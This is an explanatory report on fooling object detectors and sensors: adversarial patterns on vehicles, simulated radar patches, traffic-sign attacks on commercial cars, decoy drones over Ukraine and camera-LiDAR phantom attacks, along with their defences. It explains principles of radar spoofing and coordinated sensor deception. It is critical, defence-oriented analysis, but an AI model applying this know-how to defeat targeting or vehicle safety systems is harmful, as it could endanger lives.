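The strips around the car worked better than the roof sheet on screen but worse outdoors. Du and colleagues found this reversal with their own patterns, so it does not come from comparing two different studies. On screen, their strips lowered the score by 81 per cent and their roof sheet by 71 per cent. Outdoors on the side street, the roof sheet still lowered it by 66 to 80 per cent across sun, shade and movement (ratios of 0.197 to 0.343), while the strips lowered it by only 25 to 57 per cent.

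Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work by changing the car's surroundings. A computer can place the strips perfectly but a person cannot, and a slight change of viewpoint or a badly laid strip alters the relation between pattern and car. The roof sheet moves with the car and stays in view. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, which they could have done by misplacing the strips on screen to see how quickly the effect disappeared.

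The roof sheet was sometimes less effective outdoors than on screen. It had lowered scores by 88 per cent in the on-screen car park test, but the outdoor ratios were 0.208 for a blue car in the shade, 0.509 for a grey one in the sun and 0.746 for a white one in the sun. If the white car normally scored 0.95, it would still have averaged about 0.71, and most detectors would report it.

Even a low ratio does not guarantee that a car stays hidden. A detector that scores a car at 0.95 in a quarter of the frames and near zero in the rest produces a ratio of about 0.25. These videos run at 25 frames per second, so the detector would still find the car about six times a second.

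The screen tests were wrong about both the size of the effect and the order of the placements, which is a reason for caution about attacks tested only on a computer. Part of the discrepancy comes from the choice of measure. Detection precision, or mean average precision, is a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects, misplaces them or reports false ones. By that measure, the roof sheet was already the strongest pattern on screen. Woo and Lee also conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow while computing the pattern does not help the attacker. Their score reductions support this, but when measured by detection precision, the patterns computed with simulated weather were stronger in all three placements.

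Both teams gave the attacker generous conditions. They had full access to the detector, and Du and colleagues computed their patterns from photographs of the street and car park where they later tested them. Someone protecting a parked launcher could take such photographs in advance, but the crew of a moving launcher could not.

### Height and the number of pixels

A printed pattern can fool image recognition only if the camera captures it clearly. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American think tank RAND, describes a test with a Jeep in high desert and dense foliage. The team attached patterns to the Jeep, laid others along its route and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). In earlier on-screen tests, the team's patterns had reduced the detection rates of three detectors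 to nearly zero. Outdoors, the patterns confused the detectors at lower altitudes but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the video no longer showed them clearly.

Du and colleagues still had large effects at 40 and 60 metres, so 30 metres is not a general limit. What matters is how many pixels the pattern fills:

pixels across the pattern = width of the pattern ÷ width of ground that one pixel covers

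A pattern one metre wide is 50 pixels across if each pixel covers 2 centimetres of ground, but only about three pixels across if each covers 30 centimetres, and nearly all its detail disappears. The side operating the camera chooses the camera and lens, and a sharper camera or a longer lens lets the pattern work from further away.

In the RAND scenario, surveillance aircraft search for a valuable target from as far as 250 kilometres away. The team estimates that a pattern might have to be at least the size of a football field at that distance, which is practical only for something that rarely moves. But a small attack drone that recognises its target at the end of its flight may be only tens of metres away, close to the distances at which printed patterns have worked. The pattern would then start to take effect just as the drone made its final identification.

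### Radar images

Ink has no useful effect on radar, so hiding a vehicle or ship from radar imaging requires changing the echo. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, computed patterns that darken parts of a ship in a radar image. Earlier attacks replaced part of the image with a conspicuous block. This one reduces the brightness but keeps the ship's general shape, so an analyst is less likely to notice.

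The patterns cut the precision of YOLOv5, a later relative of YOLOv3, from 97.9 to 37.2 per cent and raised the share of ships it missed from 4 to 41 per cent. Although meant to hide ships, they also increased false alarms from about one in every 23 images to one per image. The same patterns weakened several other YOLO detectors that the team had not computed them for.

The team simulated all of this by altering 100 images from an existing collection, and used neither a radar nor a transmitter. A real attacker would have to send a signal that combined with the ship's echo to produce the right darkening after processing, which is closer to spoofing than to camouflage. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar target recognition, nobody had physically demonstrated any attack of this kind, and the attacks that researchers call "physical" are computer models of physical objects.

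The RAND team simulated a simpler method, a small metal corner reflector that bounces radar back towards its source. Adding one to the centre of each vehicle in the images cut a detector's precision from 57 to 32 per cent, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect. The team considers reflectors a poor way to hide vehicles because a bright spot attracts attention. It also doubts that an enemy who could transmit false echoes would bother with patterns that fool only software, since the same equipment could deceive human analysts. The attenuation study gives one possible reason to use such patterns, which is that an analyst has no cause to look again at an image with no obvious interference. But the transmitter would need to track the radar very precisely, and it is unknown whether anyone could do this well enough.

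### Most patterns fail against commercial cars

The strongest evidence that laboratory attacks fail against finished products comes from traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models whose software they could not inspect. They reproduced three published attacks, using publicly available detectors to compute the patterns, and stuck the patterns on stop signs and speed limit signs. On the roof of a car park, they drove each car slowly past the signs.

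Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute detector, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original researchers' tests on unfamiliar detectors. Both successes were against one car model's stop sign detection. As with the strips around the car, laboratory scores were a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8 per cent, fooled none of the cars, and one of the two that worked had a published rate of only 18.9 per cent.

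Three of the four cars remembered a sign after it had gone. The researchers showed the car a sign for as little as a second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot, and the car still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary trackers keep a detection for about three seconds at most. With such a memory, a pattern that hides a sign has to work every time the car might detect it, while a false sign has to work only once. If the car has *n* independent chances to detect the sign, then:

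chance of hiding a real sign = *p*ⁿ

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Here *p* is the chance that the pattern hides the sign on one occasion, and *q* is the chance that a false sign fools the car on one occasion. Over ten occasions, the pattern has only a 35 per cent chance of hiding the sign every time if *p* is 90 per cent, while the false sign has a 65 per cent chance of fooling the car at least once even if *q* is just 10 per cent.

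When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to allow for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from between about 50 and 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less. Memory cannot fully explain why the cars resisted, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that the patterns fooled had it. Differences between the commercial software and the detectors used to compute the patterns may matter more.

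Memory in a weapon would make it harder to hide a launcher from a drone that watches it for several minutes. It would also make a false target persist after a single error, unless the system required repeated detections before accepting a target.

### The dispute over military relevance

Zhang and colleagues at RAND conclude that patterns designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US armed forces than academic research implies. The attacker cannot choose the camera's angle or resolution, must know a lot about the detector, and often has cheaper options such as ordinary camouflage. Woo and Lee's control test supports the last point. A sheet of random colours on a vehicle's roof, designed without any computation, cut detection precision from 56 to 20 per cent on screen.

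The RAND team also argues that a vehicle cannot stay hidden for long from a video camera. If a pattern works in 99 per cent of frames and the camera records 30 frames per second, the detector finds the vehicle on average once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds. The argument assumes that each frame is an independent trial. Successive frames show nearly the same view of the same pattern, so misses are likely to come in long runs. The average rate of detection would be the same, but the vehicle might stay hidden for a minute and then be detected in many frames in a row.

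One argument against the reassuring view is that patterns can transfer, so that one computed on a particular model also fools another. In a separate RAND experiment, an image classifier was 73 per cent accurate on small, simple pictures. Attackers who knew everything about it reduced this to 8 per cent, and attackers who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18 per cent. Secrecy therefore gave the model very little protection, although both groups could alter every pixel, which no printed sheet can do, and the second group's substitute data came from much the same source as the original.

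In the traffic-sign tests, by contrast, patterns rarely transferred to commercial products, probably because transfer works best between similar detectors. The radar patterns did transfer, but between detectors of one family that worked on the same kind of images. If so, a weapon built on an open-source detector would be at more risk than one with an unusual design and its own training data. Cheap drones are the most likely to use open-source software.

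Conspicuous patterns may also be easy to detect. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten trained a detector to find ten published patterns pasted onto satellite images, and it found them almost perfectly. But it was tested on the same ten patterns it was trained on, so it might miss a new one. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) computed patterns that blend in better with an aircraft's own colours than standard ones and were about as effective. They tested these only on screen, using five images and a separate pattern for each, so the method is far from a paint scheme that works from every direction.

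The most serious gap in the RAND analysis, which the team openly acknowledges, is that it leaves out false targets. Its conclusion does not cover a pattern on a bus roof that makes a detector report a military vehicle. The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries* describes a related worry, that an enemy could make a friendly vehicle look hostile. Du and colleagues and the RAND team only tried to hide vehicles, so their outdoor tests do not show how well false targets would work from the air. The same limits on distance and resolution would apply. But a system that remembers earlier detections favours false targets over hidden ones, and mistaking a bus for a military vehicle is the deadlier error. Such a pattern would also test the commander's legal duty to verify targets.

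### Mixing models, resolutions and sensors

To defend against these patterns, RAND recommends examining the same scene in several ways. A system can enlarge or shrink each image and run separate detectors at different scales, because a pattern that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them. It can also add a different type of sensor, since a printed sheet that fools a camera does not affect a radar image or intercepted radio messages.

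A second image recognition model provides much weaker confirmation than a second type of sensor, because the same printed pattern can fool both models. Radar gives more independent confirmation, although one object can sometimes fool two types of sensor.

Adding sensors also fails if the software combines their data badly. The RAND team cites an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of its three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed as well. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded her earlier track each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The team recommends keeping a continuous record of each object, even when its label changes. If radar and camera disagree about a hidden launcher, the system should send the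 images to a person instead of accepting the camera's result over the radar's.

### Adversarial training and its limits

Adversarial training exposes a detector to attacks while it learns. At each step, a computer looks for a pattern that fools the current version of the detector, and then adjusts the detector to give the right answer anyway:

choose θ to minimise the average over *x* of [the highest loss that any allowed *P* can cause]

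Here θ stands for the detector's internal numbers, *x* is a training image, *P* is an adversarial pattern, and the loss measures how wrong the detector's answer is. The bracketed part is the attacker's search, so the attacks its designers try limit how good the defence can be.

The RAND radar test shows the method's promise. After the team retrained the detector on images with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, its precision recovered from 32 to 56 per cent, almost the original 57. But the team retrained it against only one known trick, and did not test whether an attacker could find a new arrangement that would defeat the improved detector.

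The formula's main weakness is that designers have to decide which sizes, positions and types of pattern count as "allowed". A detector hardened against roof sheets may still fail when the pattern lies on the ground. Woo and Lee therefore recommend training with realistic placements, not just altered pixels. Wider coverage takes more computing, because every training step includes its own attack, and it often makes the detector less accurate on ordinary images.

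Other defences in the RAND tests had similar drawbacks. Scrambling the pixels before classification made attacks much less effective but lowered accuracy by 20 per cent. Splitting the training data to build three models, so that two could be kept in reserve, made each model weaker. The same attack cut their accuracy to between 10 and 12 per cent, instead of 18.

In war, each side would also respond to the other. The RAND team expects that once defenders discover a pattern, they can develop a fix by training against it, which may take days or weeks, and send out the new software within hours of finishing it. Discovery is harder, because a pattern that hides a launcher triggers no alarm. Defenders can learn more easily from a false target, since someone eventually finds out what the weapon hit, but the strike may already have killed people.

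### What GARD and SABER have tested

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the GARD programme because most defences worked only against particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* describes the programme's aims as protection against broad categories of attack and better ways to test defences. The programme's researchers built Armory, which runs known attacks against a defence in repeatable scenarios, and a shared library of attacks and defences. They also released a collection of images of printed patterns photographed in real settings.

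Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said in 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the programme was then winding down, with no further money in the next budget. Turek gave no figures for how well the defences worked. GARD produced useful testing tools, but neither its public summary nor Turek's account shows that it solved the problem it was created to address.

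Its successor, SABER, tests complete machines in realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month plan for a team of specialists to repeatedly attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The team may combine patterns with other methods, such as hacking.

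The test ground vehicles carry cameras and LiDAR, and the drones carry ordinary and thermal cameras. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder asks whether defeating one sensor would be enough, and the agency replies that the team must consider effects on several. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. In May, the American software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract that includes field tests, so the work may continue into 2028.

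## Decoy drones and false radar targets over Ukraine

Using decoy drones, unlike printing an adversarial pattern, requires no knowledge of the classifier being fooled. Russia sends cheap foam and wooden drones into Ukraine among its armed ones, and they look the same on radar. Ukrainian crews can shoot at everything and run down their ammunition, or hold fire and risk letting a warhead through.

### What a radar measures

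A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and examines the echo. The delay gives the range, by the same formula as for LiDAR. The change in frequency gives the speed towards or away from the radar:

speed = frequency shift × wavelength ÷ 2

The strength of the echo gives a rough idea of size, after a correction for range. The pulse spreads out on the way to the object and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so:

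echo strength is proportional to σ ÷ range⁴

Here σ is the radar cross-section, an area that expresses how strongly an object reflects radar waves back to their source. Doubling the range makes the echo 16 times weaker. The radar has already measured the range, so it can work out σ, but σ is a poor guide to physical size because it also depends on material, shape and viewing angle. A small metal plate facing the radar squarely can return a stronger echo than a large aircraft whose surfaces deflect the waves elsewhere.

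### Recording a pulse and sending it back

One way to deceive a radar is to record its pulse electronically and transmit an altered copy. This is spoofing in the strict sense, and it can make a target appear where there is none. Delaying the copy makes the target seem further away, by 150 metres for every millionth of a second. Shifting the frequency gives it a false speed, and increasing the power makes it look bigger. Navies have used increased power to hide aircraft carriers, whose echoes are much larger than those of their escorts. The escorts carried transmitters that strengthened their own echoes until they looked like carriers too.

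As with LiDAR, a delayed copy of the radar's signal can only make an object appear farther away. If the radar keeps changing its timing and waveform, it is hard to place a phantom closer than the spoofing transmitter. The radar can also check whether an object's range and frequency shift agree. If the range grows by 100 metres every second, the frequency shift should correspond to a speed of 100 metres per second. A device that alters only the delay fails this test, but one that alters delay and frequency together can pass it.

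A second radar at another site provides a better check. Each radar places the phantom somewhere on the straight line from that radar through the device. The two lines cross only at the device, so the radars report different positions for the phantom. They would report the same position for a decoy drone, because it is a real object.

### A small drone with a large echo

Russia's two main decoys are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. According to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), both carry a Luneburg lens, which makes their radar signature similar enough to an armed Shahed's that defenders treat them as a threat. The Shahed is an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran.

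A Luneburg lens is a ball that bends radio waves. It bends them because its refractive index, a measure of how much a material slows a wave, falls gradually from the centre to the surface, where it matches that of air. Waves from a distant radar enter on one side and curve to a single point on the other, where a metal layer reflects them back towards the radar. The lens does this over a wide range of angles, whereas a flat plate must face the radar squarely. Some stealth aircraft carry removable lenses to make them visible to radar during training and to hide their true radar signature.

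The radar's other data on a Gerbera, including its position and speed, are accurate. Watching it for longer only confirms that something is flying there. In the Associated Press investigation *Operation False Target* (November 2024), Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, called each drone "just a point on the radar". A Ukrainian sharpshooter told the agency that crews learned what kind of drone they had faced only after shooting it down. In July 2026, Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reported that Ukrainian air defences still could not distinguish decoys from attack drones.

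Some decoy drones are now also armed or used for reconnaissance. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) relays an analysis by HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, of an enlarged Gerbera with a 25-kilogram warhead. HUR says one such drone turned up on Poland's Baltic coast in September. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new decoy drone is all Chinese parts* describes another decoy that can carry 15 kilograms, compared with up to 90 for a Shahed. Other decoys carry cameras that locate air defences for the drones and missiles behind them. UNITED24 Media reports that in February Ukrainians found a Gerbera with a mount for small attack drones.

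### How many of the drones are decoys

Reports that half the drones are decoys mostly go back to 2024, when a person familiar with Russian production and a Ukrainian electronics expert told the Associated Press that decoys made up more than half. Maurin repeats a figure of 50 per cent from media reports. Ukrainian News says decoys may account for up to 50 per cent of the drones in a single mass launch.

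Later counts put the share of decoys lower. Ukrainian officials began publishing the approximate number of armed drones in September 2025, and *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) adds up these figures by month. Ihnat also put decoys at 40 per cent in October 2025, in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reports an analyst's estimate for May 2026.

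| Period | Decoys as a share of drones launched | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | More than 50% | Associated Press |
| September 2025 | 42% | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | 42% | Anokhin |
| November 2025 | 38% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 40% or 38% | Anokhin; Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| February 2026 | Up to 37% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| April 2026 | 35% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
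| May 2026 | 30–40% | Militarnyi |
| July 2026 | 35–40% in large attacks | Frontliner |

The two figures for December use the same total of 5,131 drones, so a difference of a few percentage points between sources means little. If crews cannot identify a drone in flight, the count must depend partly on wreckage, and nobody examines every wreck.

The share of decoys varies widely between attacks, which the monthly averages do not show. On the night of 5 to 6 December 2025, Russia launched 653 drones, of which about 300 were armed and the rest, 54 per cent, were decoys. Anokhin found that up to 80 per cent of the drones could be armed in small attacks on particular targets.

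Jet-powered Shaheds have since changed the mix of drones Russia launches. h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest, reports that they made up 1,126 of about 1,960 drones launched in the last full week of November. If all the decoys were propeller-driven, they made up at most 43 per cent of the total.

Decoys also distort measures of how well the defence works. Anokhin counts 886 hits in December 2025, which is 17 per cent of all drones launched but 29 per cent of the armed ones. The higher figure is right only if every hit came from an armed drone. But Anokhin's hits and interceptions add up exactly to the number launched, so the hits may include decoys that got past the defences. If decoys get through as often as armed drones, which is likely when crews cannot tell them apart, the true rate for armed drones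 is nearer 17 per cent.

### What the decoys cost each side

Frontliner prices a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000, so Russia can launch about 20 Gerberas for the price of one Shahed at the low end of that range. Maurin gives an upper limit of $10,000 for the decoys. In late 2024, the Russian factory made about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day, according to the Associated Press. Frontliner reports that the plan for 2026 is more evenly split, with roughly 50,000 decoys and 60,000 attack drones.

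Maurin puts the cost of a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A $1 million missile costs 400 times as much as a $2,500 Gerbera decoy. Firing a missile is the worst case, and Ukrainian crews also use jamming, gunfire and interceptor drones. The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor, costs $2,500 by Maurin's figures, about the same as a Gerbera. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May 2026.

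Cheap interceptors let defenders deal with decoys without identifying them. They reduce the cost of acting on a false alarm, which lowers the action threshold from the missile-warning example. If the interceptors are cheap enough, shooting at everything makes sense again.

Russia responded with faster jet drones, the newest of which fly at up to 600 kilometres an hour, and the number launched rose from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July. Frontliner said in July that interceptor drones could not catch them, although Anokhin had mentioned reports of Stings doing so in 2025. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) reports that the share of all drones intercepted fell from 90.1 per cent in June to 86.8 per cent in July. In the last full week of November, Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of the jets and 91 per cent of the other drones, according to General Staff figures in *Ukraine shot down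 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026).

Russia's gain from the decoys is harder to measure. Anokhin thinks their main use is to exhaust the defences so that more of the expensive missiles get through. Yet drones had their lowest hit rates in the mass attacks, which contain the most decoys. Hits amounted to 20 per cent of the armed drones launched on 5 to 6 December, but 72.5 per cent on 17 December. This does not prove that decoys fail, because mass attacks often go deep into Ukraine, past more defences, while many smaller ones strike near the front, where flights are short. A fair test would compare attacks of similar size on similar targets but with different shares of decoys, and would also count missile hits.

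### When to leave a drone alone

Suppose 100 drones approach, half of them decoys. A crew with only a radar fires one interceptor at each, and every interceptor hits. The crew then gets a second sensor, which identifies 80 per cent of the decoys but mistakes 2 per cent of the armed drones for decoys. If the crew holds fire on every drone the sensor identifies as a decoy, it avoids wasting 40 interceptors on decoys but lets one armed drone through.

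The crew saves 41 interceptors, including the one it did not fire at the armed drone. In purely financial terms, trusting the sensor is worthwhile if one armed drone does less damage than those interceptors cost. If interceptors cost $2,500 each, the total is about $100,000. A drone with 50 kilograms of explosive can easily do more damage than that to a substation or a block of flats, so the crew should shoot at everything. If interceptors cost $1 million each, the total is $41 million, and holding fire looks sensible unless people are likely to die.

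The answer also depends on how common decoys are:

| Share of decoys | Decoys cleared | Armed drones cleared | Chance that a cleared drone is armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 50% | 40 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 40% | 32 | 1.2 | 3.6% |
| 20% | 16 | 1.6 | 9.1% |

The same sensor is therefore much less trustworthy in a small, targeted attack than in a mass attack.

A shortage of interceptors makes the second sensor far more valuable. If the crew has only 60 interceptors and picks targets at random, it stops about 30 armed drones and 20 get through. With the sensor, it can fire at all 59 drones the sensor did not clear, and only one armed drone gets through. In this example, fewer armed drones get through if the crew trusts the sensor whenever it has fewer than 98 interceptors.

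Spare interceptors help even when the crew starts with 100, because interceptors sometimes miss. If each has a 90 per cent chance of hitting, firing once at every drone lets an average of five armed drones through. With the interceptors saved by using the sensor, the crew can fire again at any uncleared drone that survives, which reduces the average to about 1.5, including the one cleared by mistake. This works only if there is time for a second shot.

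The crew also does not have to treat the sensor's result as final. It can fire at the uncleared drones first, then use any remaining ammunition on the cleared ones. Using the sensor to set priorities reduces waste during a shortage without guaranteeing any drone safe passage.

Russia can invalidate the calculation by arming some of the decoys. Suppose one decoy in ten carries a warhead, and the sensor recognises the type of drone but cannot detect what is inside. Four of the 40 cleared decoys then carry explosives, so five armed drones get through instead of one, even though the sensor makes no more mistakes than before.

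### What a second sensor could add

Ukrainian defenders use several sources besides radar. Microphone networks pick up engine noise, and ground crews watch with searchlights, cameras and thermal sights. Pilots of interceptor drones see the target through the interceptor's camera in the last part of the chase.

Microphones, thermal sights and cameras could in principle help to separate a Gerbera from a Shahed. The Gerbera's lens enlarges its radar echo but does not change its engine noise, heat or visible size. Its smaller engine should sound different and give off less heat. But wind and other engines can mask the sound, and cloud blocks both cameras and thermal sights. A camera also needs the distance to judge size, since a small drone nearby looks as big as a larger one further away. Radar can measure that distance accurately because the decoy does not falsify it.

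Ukraine does not appear to have published how often any of these sensors correctly identifies a decoy or wrongly clears an armed drone. These rates cannbe worked out from the published interception figures, which count armed drones and decoys together. The 80 and 2 per cent in the example are therefore assumptions. Even a small change in the second figure matters, because if the sensor cleared 10 per cent of armed drones instead of 2, five would get through.

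The interceptor's camera probably gives the clearest view of a drone, but only after the crew has launched the interceptor. A pilot who recognises a decoy may still be able to turn to another target. But when a $2,500 interceptor is already close to a drone that might carry a warhead, the pilot has little reason not to hit it. Russia has fitted the enlarged Gerbera with a rear-facing camera to detect approaching interceptors, which may make it harder to get a close view.

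Cameras can also be deceived. In Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, describes Shaheds carrying mock-ups of an air-to-air missile. Russia had put real ones on some Shaheds in late 2025. Beskrestnov says the mock-ups are meant to intimidate pilots and draw interceptor crews towards those drones. A crew that chose its first targets by camera could chase the drones carrying mock-ups.

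A drone's speed on radar may now be one of the more useful clues to whether it is a decoy. A foam drone with a propeller cannot keep up with a jet, so a fast echo probably means an armed drone. Ihnat counted more than 4,000 jet drones and 4,740 propeller drones launched in October 2026, according to Rushton. If decoys still made up 40 per cent of the total and all had propellers, about three-quarters of the propeller drones were decoys. Faster drones also leave defenders less time to check what they are. A drone flying at 170 kilometres an hour takes about 18 minutes to cover 50 kilometres, and one flying at 500 takes six. Russia could also remove the clue by building a jet-powered decoy, though the engine would add to the cost.

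### The disputed count from Kosovo

Decoys fooled much more expensive forces in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over the conflict in Kosovo. The Yugoslav army set out mock tanks and guns. NATO pilots mostly flew high to avoid air defences, so they had to recognise targets from several kilometres away.

The number of decoys NATO hit remains disputed. In its review that September, NATO acknowledged only a small number, while Yugoslav officers claimed far more. The counts of real vehicles hit differ just as widely. At the end of the campaign, American officials said NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks. In September, NATO lowered this to 93 tanks hit. In 2000, Newsweek reported that an unreleased US Air Force investigation had found only 14 destroyed tanks on the ground.

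The difference between 93 and 14 does not measure how many decoys were hit, because NATO argued that the Yugoslav army had removed damaged vehicles before investigators arrived, and some bombs may have missed or struck existing wrecks. But if pilots reported a decoy as a destroyed tank, a check based on their reports and cockpit video could repeat the mistake. Inspection on the ground was more independent, but it came weeks too late to prevent any bombs from being wasted.

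### Decoys and automated classifiers

The Kosovo decoys deceived people, and the Gerbera exploits a limit of radar that affects both people and software. Public writing on whether decoys also work against a trained classifier is largely conjecture. Maurin argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. Maurin's evidence is a fake radio call near Pokrovsk in January 2025, after which Russian soldiers came out of a bunker to check a trench. That was a human reaction, and Maurin says that the effect on automated classifiers is proposed, not observed. Maurin founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

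A new decoy may fool a classifier at first, but a classifier trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake. A decoy that fails to fool the classifier may still take up an analyst's attention or some of the system's capacity before it is rejected. Maurin calls both effects hypotheses.

Training a classifier can help only if decoys and armed drones differ in the sensor data. If a Gerbera and a Shahed return the same echo at the same speed, more radar data will not separate them, and the classifier also needs sound, heat or an image. It also needs correct labels, which means someone has to find and examine the wreckage. A classifier trained on unarmed Gerberas might mistake the enlarged version, which carries a warhead, for another unarmed Gerbera and clear it.

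## Making a camera and a LiDAR agree on a false object

A spoofed LiDAR may report a pedestrian on an empty road, but a camera pointed at the same spot should show only tarmac. The usual defence against phantoms is to reject any object that one sensor reports and another does not. *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a survey of 48 studies of self-driving cars by Khan, Islam and Hasan, reports that researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend adding others without testing whether that would stop the attack. The defence fails if an attacker can make both sensors report the same false object, and it may also fail if the software merges the sensors' data before comparing them.

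### How early fusion merges the data

In late fusion, the comparison is explicit. The camera's detector draws a rectangle around each object in the image, and the LiDAR's detector draws a three-dimensional box. The software projects the box onto the image and treats the two as one object if they overlap enough:

area that both cover ÷ total area that they cover > τ

Here τ is a threshold the designer chooses. A phantom that exists only in the LiDAR data has no matching rectangle, so the software can flag it.

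Early fusion works in a different order:

1. A neural network gives each pixel of the camera image a set of scores, such as 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.05 for "car".
2. The software calculates which pixel lies in the direction of each LiDAR point.
3. It attaches that pixel's scores to the point, which until then held only a position and the strength of the echo.
4. A single detector examines the points with their attached scores and produces boxes, each with one confidence score.

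The second step depends on the calibration, meaning the exact position and angle of the LiDAR relative to the camera. Once the software has used it to express a point as seen from the camera, the horizontal position is simple:

pixels to the right of the image centre = *f* × *X* ÷ *Z*

Here *X* is the point's distance to the right, *Z* is its distance ahead, and *f* is a constant of the camera, in pixels. If *f* is 700, a point 2 metres to the right and 28 metres ahead appears 50 pixels to the right of the image's centre.

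This calculation pairs each LiDAR point with whatever the camera recorded in that direction, without checking that both came from the same object. The detector may have learned in training to discount points whose camera scores do not fit, but its output does not show whether it did. To compare the camera's objects with the LiDAR's, the designer would have to run extra detectors that list each sensor's objects separately.

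### 342 phantoms accepted in 400 scenes

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested what happens when false camera and LiDAR data match. They used 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives with camera images and LiDAR data. They inserted a phantom car or pedestrian into each scene, 20 to 40 metres ahead, by pasting a picture into the camera image and adding a cluster of points at the corresponding position in the LiDAR data. They then ran software built around PointPillars, a detector for LiDAR data. A phantom counted as accepted if the software reported the right kind of object in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5.

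| Phantom | Attempts | Accepted | Share | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 | 88% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83% | 0.56 |
| Both | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

Khan and Hasan call these confidence scores alarmingly high, which is fair for the cars. For the pedestrians, the median score was 0.56, so half of the accepted phantoms were within 0.06 of the rejection threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.56 would have cut the success rate for pedestrians from 83 to about 42 per cent, but the software would also have missed some real pedestrians.

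The test simulated both attacks instead of carrying them out on real sensors. The pasted picture stood in for an infrared laser that projects a pattern onto the road, and the added points stood in for a LiDAR injection attack. The test therefore assumed that both attacks had worked perfectly. Each scene was also a single frame, so the results do not show whether a tracker would have kept the phantom across frames.

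### Whether the camera made any difference

A more basic problem is that the study lacks single-sensor controls. Khan and Hasan did not report how many phantoms the software accepted when they altered only the LiDAR data or only the image. The matching picture would have added nothing if false LiDAR points alone had succeeded in 85 per cent of scenes, whereas agreement between the sensors would have been decisive if they had succeeded in 20 per cent. A further control would place the picture and the points in different positions to test whether the software detects the mismatch.

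The false detection may have depended mainly on the LiDAR data. The standard version of PointPillars uses no camera, as Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) explain in *PointPillars*. Khan and Hasan describe their software as an early-fusion system that uses PointPillars for its last step, but they do not name the network that supplied the camera scores. One of their figures shows an unmodified camera view beside LiDAR data with a phantom pedestrian, and in the caption they attribute the detection to the injected points.

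Its training may also have made PointPillars more likely to mistake the phantoms for real cars, as with the injected cars in the *ATLAS* simulations. Lang and colleagues pasted 15 cars from other KITTI scenes into each training scene. Khan and Hasan also built their phantoms from objects in KITTI training scenes, so the detector may have been trained on the same cars. Interpreting the 88 per cent also requires knowing how often the detector found real cars at the same distances.

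The study therefore shows that realistic false data in both sensors usually fools this software, but not that an attacker needed to falsify both or that fusion made the software easier to fool.

### Making the phantom outdoors

To produce the same data with real equipment, an attacker would have to make the two false signals coincide in space and time. Khan and Hasan assume that the attacker can estimate the calibration by observing the vehicle or studying its software. The estimate has to be accurate, because an error of one degree shifts the picture by about half a metre at a distance of 30 metres. That is almost the full width of a pedestrian, but only a third of the width of a car.

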